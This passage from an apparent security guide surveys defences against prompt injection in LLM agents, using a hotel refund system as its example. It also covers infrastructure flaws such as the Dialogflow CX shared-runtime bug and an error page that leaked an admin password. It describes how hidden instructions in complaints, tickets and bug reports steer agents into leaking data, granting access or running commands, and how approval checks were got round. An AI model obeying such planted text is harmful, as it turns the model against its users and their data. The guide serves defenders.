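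Ji and colleagues therefore clear the agent's context after each request. A separate model picks out the old entries that the next request needs, and each entry keeps a label showing whether it came from the user or a tool. Clearing the context makes the agent safer, but the agent may also lose something the manager told it. In a test with several cooperating agents, the method used 32% fewer tokens on travel tasks and 39% fewer on mortgage tasks, but users had to send 3.13 messages per travel task instead of 2.67. In a single-agent test, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools, but rose from 76% to 78% on tasks with one tool and from 67% to 78% on tasks with three or more.

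### A reader without tools

A commenter in the discussion thread *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) proposed using one model context to read tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code between them. A malicious ticket could still mislead the first context, but that context would have no tools to act with. However, if the code passes a free-form summary from the first context to the second, the summary can include the attacker's instructions.

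Prompt Flow Integrity, a defence that Kim and colleagues proposed in March 2025, deals with this by hiding the guest's text from the agent that has the tools. If a manager asks for a refund for the guest who complained about parking, the agent that issues the refund doesn't see the text of the complaint.

1. The trusted agent, which has the manager's full permissions, calls a tool to fetch the complaint. Code stores the text and gives the agent only a label, such as `#DATA0`.
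2. The trusted agent asks an untrusted agent to find the booking number in `#DATA0`. The untrusted agent reads the raw text, with few or no permissions of its own.
3. Code stores the answer too, and returns another label, `#DATA1`.
4. The trusted agent calls `refund` with `#DATA1`. Because a value from an untrusted source is about to enter a privileged tool, code stops and shows the manager the value and where it came from.
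5. If she approves, code replaces the label with the real number and the refund goes ahead.

The system also requires the user's approval before showing an answer that contains untrusted text or letting the trusted agent treat such text as instructions. It treats all tool results as untrusted by default, but developers and users can mark particular sources as trusted.

Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity on four models from 2024. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded in 81% of tasks with GPT-4o and 39% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Prompt Flow Integrity, no attacks succeeded on any of the four models. However, the researchers counted an attack as a failure whenever the system alerted the user, because she might refuse. This result therefore depends partly on the user reading the alerts and deciding correctly each time.

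The protection made the agent less capable. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed 81% of the AgentDojo tasks and the protected one 62%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent had completed. In about three quarters of them, the trusted agent had used the labels or its questions to the reader incorrectly. Newer models may handle the labels better. The protected agent also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. On a set of file-handling tasks, it took about three times as long.

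Hiding untrusted text from the privileged agent does not by itself make the values taken from that text safe. CaMeL, another defence with a reader that has no tools, plans the tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. Ji and colleagues tested it on a case in which a homeowner asked the agent to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. The plan was correct, but text added to the message made the reader return the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. CaMeL supports policies on how tools may use a value, so the outcome may depend on the developer's policies.

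The hotel can avoid this attack because it knows which guest wrote each complaint. Code can take the booking number from the complaint's own record, so the reader doesn't need to supply it. The reader can be limited to returning one item from a fixed list, such as "parking charge" or "noise", so it can't pass on instructions. A lying guest can still get her complaint into the wrong category, but she can't name someone else's booking or make up an amount.

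### Rules about where text has been

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, lets the agent read the text but tracks what it has read. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. They also label databases and other agents. While the agent works, code records where information has travelled in a graph and checks the graph against written rules before each tool call. One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered text from outside. Another blocks sensitive tools if an untrusted agent started the chain of requests, which stops the attack on the smart lock.

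On AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. The rules added only a few milliseconds per check. In tests on ordinary tasks, they wrongly blocked two of the tasks that used three or more tools (5%) and none of those that used one or two. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks that pass through several agents and relied on case studies.

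These results assume correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. Both of the wrongly blocked tasks involved reading Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted in a real deployment. This would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker's edits through, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

A hotel could easily choose the wrong label too. Its booking remarks are in its own database, so a developer might label the tool that reads them as local and trustworthy. The rule against outside text would then not apply, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The label should depend on who wrote the text, not where it is stored, since the Supabase ticket was also in the developer's own database.

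With the correct label, the rule would block every refund after the agent had read a complaint, including those the manager wanted. SEAgent can ask the user instead of refusing, which would suit the hotel better. It would still miss an attack like ForcedLeak, because its rules apply only when an agent calls a tool, and ForcedLeak's image link was in a reply.

### Proposing a refund and carrying it out

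Companies have long had one employee prepare a payment and another approve it, a practice known as separation of duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this practice to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A gate made of ordinary code allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person to decide. An executor checks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log.

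Jing tested 313 cases, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. The table shows how often disguised dangerous commands got through, excluding commands that could never have run.

| Set-up | Dangerous commands that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that compares the command's text with rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
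| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last large improvement comes from the sandbox, which limits where programs on the computer can write. Jing says this and warns against crediting the four roles. The figures in the last row come from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran suitable attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, which is close to the model's rate, but the model had predicted different ones.

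Jing also told three current models to seek approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These numbers overstate the problem because Jing counted every request for approval as granted. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its responses, and a careful person might have refused many of those requests.

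The hotel's agent can't run arbitrary commands, so most of the disguises would not work there. Jing's findings about approvals are more useful. In an early version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it, and two of seven such attempts deleted a test file. Some approvals also worked more than once. Jing fixed both problems by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid for a single use.

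The hotel can do the same with refunds by replacing the agent's `refund` tool with one that only makes a proposal:

```
propose_refund(charge_number, user):       # a tool for the agent
  charge = find_charge(charge_number)
  if charge is missing or not may_refund(user, charge):
    return "refused"
  save_proposal(user, charge)
  return "Waiting for approval on the refunds page."
```

approve(proposal_id, session):             # a button, never a tool
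  if current_role(session) != "manager":
    return "refused"
  proposal = take_proposal(proposal_id, session.user)   # works once
  if proposal is missing:
    return "refused"
  send_refund(proposal.booking, proposal.amount)
```

`save_proposal` copies the booking and the amount from the hotel's own record of the charge, and neither can change afterwards. `take_proposal` deletes the proposal as it returns it, so a second click does nothing. Text in a complaint can now cause at most an unwanted proposal. `current_role` also requires a recent login, so someone who finds the manager's laptop open an hour later can't approve the refund.

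Jing's gate does not check what prompted the agent's action. It handles a 40-euro refund the same way whether a hostile complaint prompted it or the manager requested it, so the hotel still depends on her to notice the difference.

### What a manager can approve

AppOmni recommends that a person review every privileged action by ServiceNow's agents, such as changing records or sending email, and says its attacks worked only when tools could run without this review. ServiceNow has a setting, off by default, that overrides the reviews. If an administrator turns it on for convenience, any agent with one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised.

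People also stop reading requests if they get too many. Supabase recommends approving each tool call by hand but expects users to tire of it, and warns that part of a request may be off the screen. In Kim and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, asking about every call on AgentDojo would have produced 4.11 alerts per task, and their system reduced this to 1.49. A manager who handled thirty complaints a day would still see about 45 alerts a day. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve them blindly. Neither they nor Jing measured how often people decide correctly, which is probably the largest gap in the evidence for these defences.

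The hotel can keep approval requests few by asking only about actions that move money or change accounts. Searching for rooms needs no approval, even after the agent has read a complaint. If the hotel makes ten refunds a day, the manager has ten requests to review and would probably notice an extra one.

The refunds page should get the guest's name, the charge and the amount from the database. If the model writes the explanation, a guest who has steered the model can also influence the text meant to warn the manager. The page could also show which complaint the agent read before proposing the refund, much as Prompt Flow Integrity shows the source of a value. A manager who asked for a summary of reviews and finds a refund waiting would then know which complaint to check.

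A second agent could save her time by approving the refunds, but it would have to read the complaint to judge whether a refund was justified, and the same text could steer it too. Jing quotes an industry analysis that makes a related point: separation of duties relies on people being unable to approve their own requests, but agents can approve theirs by passing them through each other.

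## Dialogflow CX and an exposed backend: what separate agents still share

The router, the dispatcher and the refunds page are ordinary programs on a server. An attacker who can change these programs, or read the passwords they use, can bypass their checks. Condition 6 therefore requires that the agents share no credentials or runtime (the environment where their code runs) that would let one reach the other. Google's chatbot service Dialogflow CX violated this condition until 2026. At another large organisation, an error page revealed the administrator's password to anyone who sent a malformed request.

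### One writable file beneath every chatbot

Companies use Dialogflow CX to build chatbots and voice assistants. A developer describes an agent's workflow in a playbook and can add short Python programs to it, called Code Blocks, for example to check what a user typed. *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by Varonis, which sells data security software, explains that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project ran them in one environment managed by Google.

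The attacker needed only permission to edit playbooks, which a company could grant for a single agent. Because playbooks can contain Code Blocks, this permission let the holder run any Python program in the shared environment, as well as change what a chatbot says. Varonis found that a Code Block could replace the file that ran everyone's Code Blocks. The attacker's version would then run for every agent that shared the environment.

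The attacker's file could read whole conversations, send them to her server and make any of these agents reply with text she chose, such as a request to log in again. She could then restore the original Code Block, so the playbook looked normal in Google's console while her file kept running. Google's logs did not record the replacement.

Suppose the hotel had built its guest and manager agents this way, in one project, and let a marketing assistant edit only the guest agent. Even if the agents had separate tool lists, the assistant, or anyone who stole his login, could have read the managers' conversations and asked the managers for their passwords in their own chat. According to Google Cloud's *Code blocks*, such code can also call an agent's tools, so he might have been able to use the managers' tools too, although Varonis doesn't report trying this.

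A hotel guest could not have started this attack, because guests can't edit playbooks. The Hacker News (2026) describes the realistic attacker as a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account.

Varonis found two further weaknesses. The shared environment could connect to any address on the internet, even if the customer had set up Google's controls against data leaving its protected services. It could also obtain an access token for one of Google's own service accounts, which programs use to identify themselves. That account had few rights, so this weakness was less serious than the writable file.

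### What Google has confirmed

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Code Blocks had been available since April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*, so the flaw may have existed for about 14 months.

Google confirmed the problem to Axios, saying it had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue and had no known indication of customer compromise (Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026)). Varonis knew of no attacks either. This is only partly reassuring, because the logs would have recorded the playbook edit that began an attack but not what followed. Google told Axios that customers don't need to do anything, while Varonis says both companies recommend checking for suspicious past edits. A company whose agents handle sensitive conversations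 should probably check.

The technical details, including the agents' ability to reach each other, are based on Varonis's tests in its own cloud environment. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no separate Google advisory and no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Neither Varonis nor Google's statement explains whether the fix gave each agent its own environment or only protected the file. According to Google's documentation, Code Blocks cannot make remote calls directly, but Varonis did so. The documentation may describe the repaired service, or a limit that Google intended but had not enforced.

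Google's release notes do list a different playbook flaw, which is easy to confuse with this one. It let users with certain roles take over a project by importing a malicious playbook. Google fixed it on 15 March 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

### An error page with the administrator's password

In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the security consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs) describe a public AI assistant at a large, unnamed organisation. The assistant's web page contained the address of its backend, the server program behind the chat. This is normal, but the backend was running in debug mode, which shows developers detailed information about errors.

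The researchers sent the backend a malformed request without logging in. The error page listed the program's environment variables, which are settings that a server passes to a program when it starts, including the administrator's username and password.

With these, the researchers logged in to the administration page, which required no second factor. They could read every conversation and uploaded file, change user accounts and alter the agents' settings. The page also displayed valid access tokens that users had received when they logged in through the organisation's Microsoft directory. One token allowed its holder to look up any user in the directory, which contained millions of employee accounts. The researchers confirmed this with a sample query and reported the problem. The organisation has since fixed it.

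The researchers bypassed the chat and sent requests to the administration page and the directory themselves, so they didn't have to deceive the agent. Tool lists couldn't block these requests, because no model wrote them. People who found OpenClaw's open control panels could bypass the chat in a similar way.

Turning off debug mode would have prevented this attack, and better handling of secrets would have limited the damage. A program that strangers can reach doesn't need the administrator's password in its settings, and an assistant usually doesn't need permission to read everyone's profile to log one person in. If each token had given access only to its owner's profile, the researchers could not have used one to search the whole directory.

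### Do these faults recur?

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. They wanted to know whether products that go through formal security reviews avoid the weaknesses common in open-source agents, and found that neither product did.

One product was an assistant that suggests fixes for bugs in GitHub projects. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions in the report. If the project's owner asked the assistant to examine that report, the assistant could run the attacker's commands on its own server. Its developers had allowed only certain commands, but some of these could start other programs. The testers used that server to reach storage that held copies of other projects.

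The other product let users build agents with their own Python tools. The tools ran with few restrictions, in an environment that still contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained after a session ended, so one user could find another's. The testers could run code through a page for debugging tools, without involving the model.

The table compares these products with the two earlier cases.

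| Fault | Dialogflow CX | SRLabs' case | Bug-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foothold reaches other people's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code can connect to outside servers | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials or internal details left within reach | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

Four cases show that the faults recur, but not how common they are. Researchers also write about systems they break into more often than those they don't. Eykholt and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the faults recur. The bug-fixing assistant's developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was safe because it already hosted other applications. Its monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

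Default settings can cause similar problems without a bug. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the service account of an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could by default read all the stored files in the customer's project. The researchers obtained the account's credentials by deploying a malicious agent, so an outsider would first need to compromise an existing agent or get someone to deploy a malicious one. Google recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs.

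Unit 42 also found that a toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore generated a policy that let one agent read the memories of all the others in the account. A hotel that accepted this default would let its guest agent read the managers' conversations, even if it had carefully separated the two agents' tools.

### A guest agent with the manager's database password

The hotel's own code has this kind of weakness, because one program holds the passwords for both the guest and manager accounts.

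Suppose the hotel adds a tool that reads travel documents that guests upload, and a bug in the tool lets a specially prepared file run code. A guest who uploads such a file can send her own queries to the database, using any password the program holds.

| What the attacker can do in the database | With the guest account | With the manager account |
|---|---|---|
| Read every guest's booking | Yes | Yes |
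| Fill the cancellation queue | Yes | Yes |
| Change room rates | No | Yes |
| Give herself the manager role | No | Yes |
| Delete the record of her actions | No | Yes, if the log is in this database |

Changing her role is the most dangerous. She edits the staff database to make her account a manager's, and the router then correctly connects her to the administrator agent. If the database also stores second-factor details, she can register her own phone and pass the fresh login too. Her queries bypass the dispatcher and the checks inside the tools.

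Even the guest account exposes every booking, because `show_my_booking` has to serve all guests and the attacker has bypassed its ownership check. The hotel can prevent this by moving the bookings behind another small program, which returns a booking only when given proof that its owner is logged in. An attacker who controlled the guest agent could then read only the bookings of guests who used it during the attack.

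### Separating what lies beneath the agents

The hotel can turn its one program into three, with a small router in front of separate guest and manager services:

```
handle(message):                         # the router's own program
  session = find_session(message.cookie)
  role    = current_role(session)
  service = SERVICES.get(role, SERVICES["guest"])
  proof   = sign(session.user, role, expires_in = 5 minutes)
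  return service.send(message.text, proof)
```

The router can read sessions and staff roles but has no access to bookings or payments. Each service has its own credentials and runs its own agent. The manager service accepts a request only if it includes a validly signed proof that names a manager. Only the router has the signing key, and the services have a different key that can only check signatures. If they all used one secret to sign and check proofs, a compromised guest service could sign a manager's proof for itself. The program that guards the bookings can check the same proof.

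**Service accounts.** Each service needs its own account for every system it uses, so that the database can refuse a guest service's request to change a room rate. Sharing an account can also defeat checks between agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how one agent could attack another in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. According to a summary by the vendor Aviatrix, a public bug report could cause an agent that sorted reports to start a more powerful agent that fixed code. The authorization check allowed the request because it came from a trusted bot account. Google removed three agent workflows in August 2026. Aviatrix recommends separate bot accounts, which would let such a check distinguish the agents.

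**Secrets.** A service should receive only its own passwords and keys. A vault, which stores secrets and releases them to approved programs, makes this easier to manage. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that Google now offers a vault for agents, along with identities that let agents log in to other services without permanent keys. But a vault adds little separation if the guest service is allowed to request the manager's secrets.

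If a tool runs code written by a user, a playbook editor or the model, each session needs a fresh environment that the server deletes when the session ends. The code should not be able to change the files that run it or connect to addresses the hotel hasn't approved. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all such code as untrusted and running it under an account with few permissions.

The services should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. Each entry should name the agent as well as the user, because both agents act from inside the hotel's system. Passwords and access tokens should never appear in the log.

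A cache keeps a copy of an earlier result to save time. If the hotel stores the results of `show_my_booking` by booking number alone, a guest who asks for booking 5513 may receive the copy saved for the booking's owner before any code checks who she is. The hotel should keep a separate cache for each service and label each saved result with the user as well as the booking number.

The hotel can test this separation on a copy of its system with invented data. Inside the guest service, a developer runs a harmless program that lists the settings it can read, the files it can change, and the databases and outside addresses it can reach. She also sends malformed requests from outside and checks that the error pages reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

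### When a shared runtime is good enough

Varonis notes that Google's shared environment "simplifies operations". If the hotel runs separate services instead, it has to install updates twice, replace two sets of passwords and combine logs from several programs to trace a fault. It also pays for a manager service that may sit idle most of the night.

Separate database accounts cost much less than separate runtimes, so even a small hotel should have them. They also limit what a faulty query in `search_rooms` can reach.

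Sharing a runtime is reasonable if the hotel's own developer wrote all the tools, none of them runs supplied code or opens uploaded files, and the same trusted people edit both agents. The seven original tools meet these conditions, but the tool for travel documents would not. A hotel that adds it should at least run it in a separate environment without any database password.

A shared program also doesn't need to hold the manager's credentials all the time. A vault can issue them for a few minutes when a manager logs in, provided the vault checks the login itself. An attacker who took over the program at night would then find no manager's credentials, but she could wait and take them when a manager logged in the next morning.

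A hotel chain with ten roles could use just two runtimes, one for the public and one for staff, with separate credentials for each role. A receptionist who compromised the staff runtime might still reach a manager's credentials, but she is an identifiable employee under contract, whereas anyone can open the guest chat.
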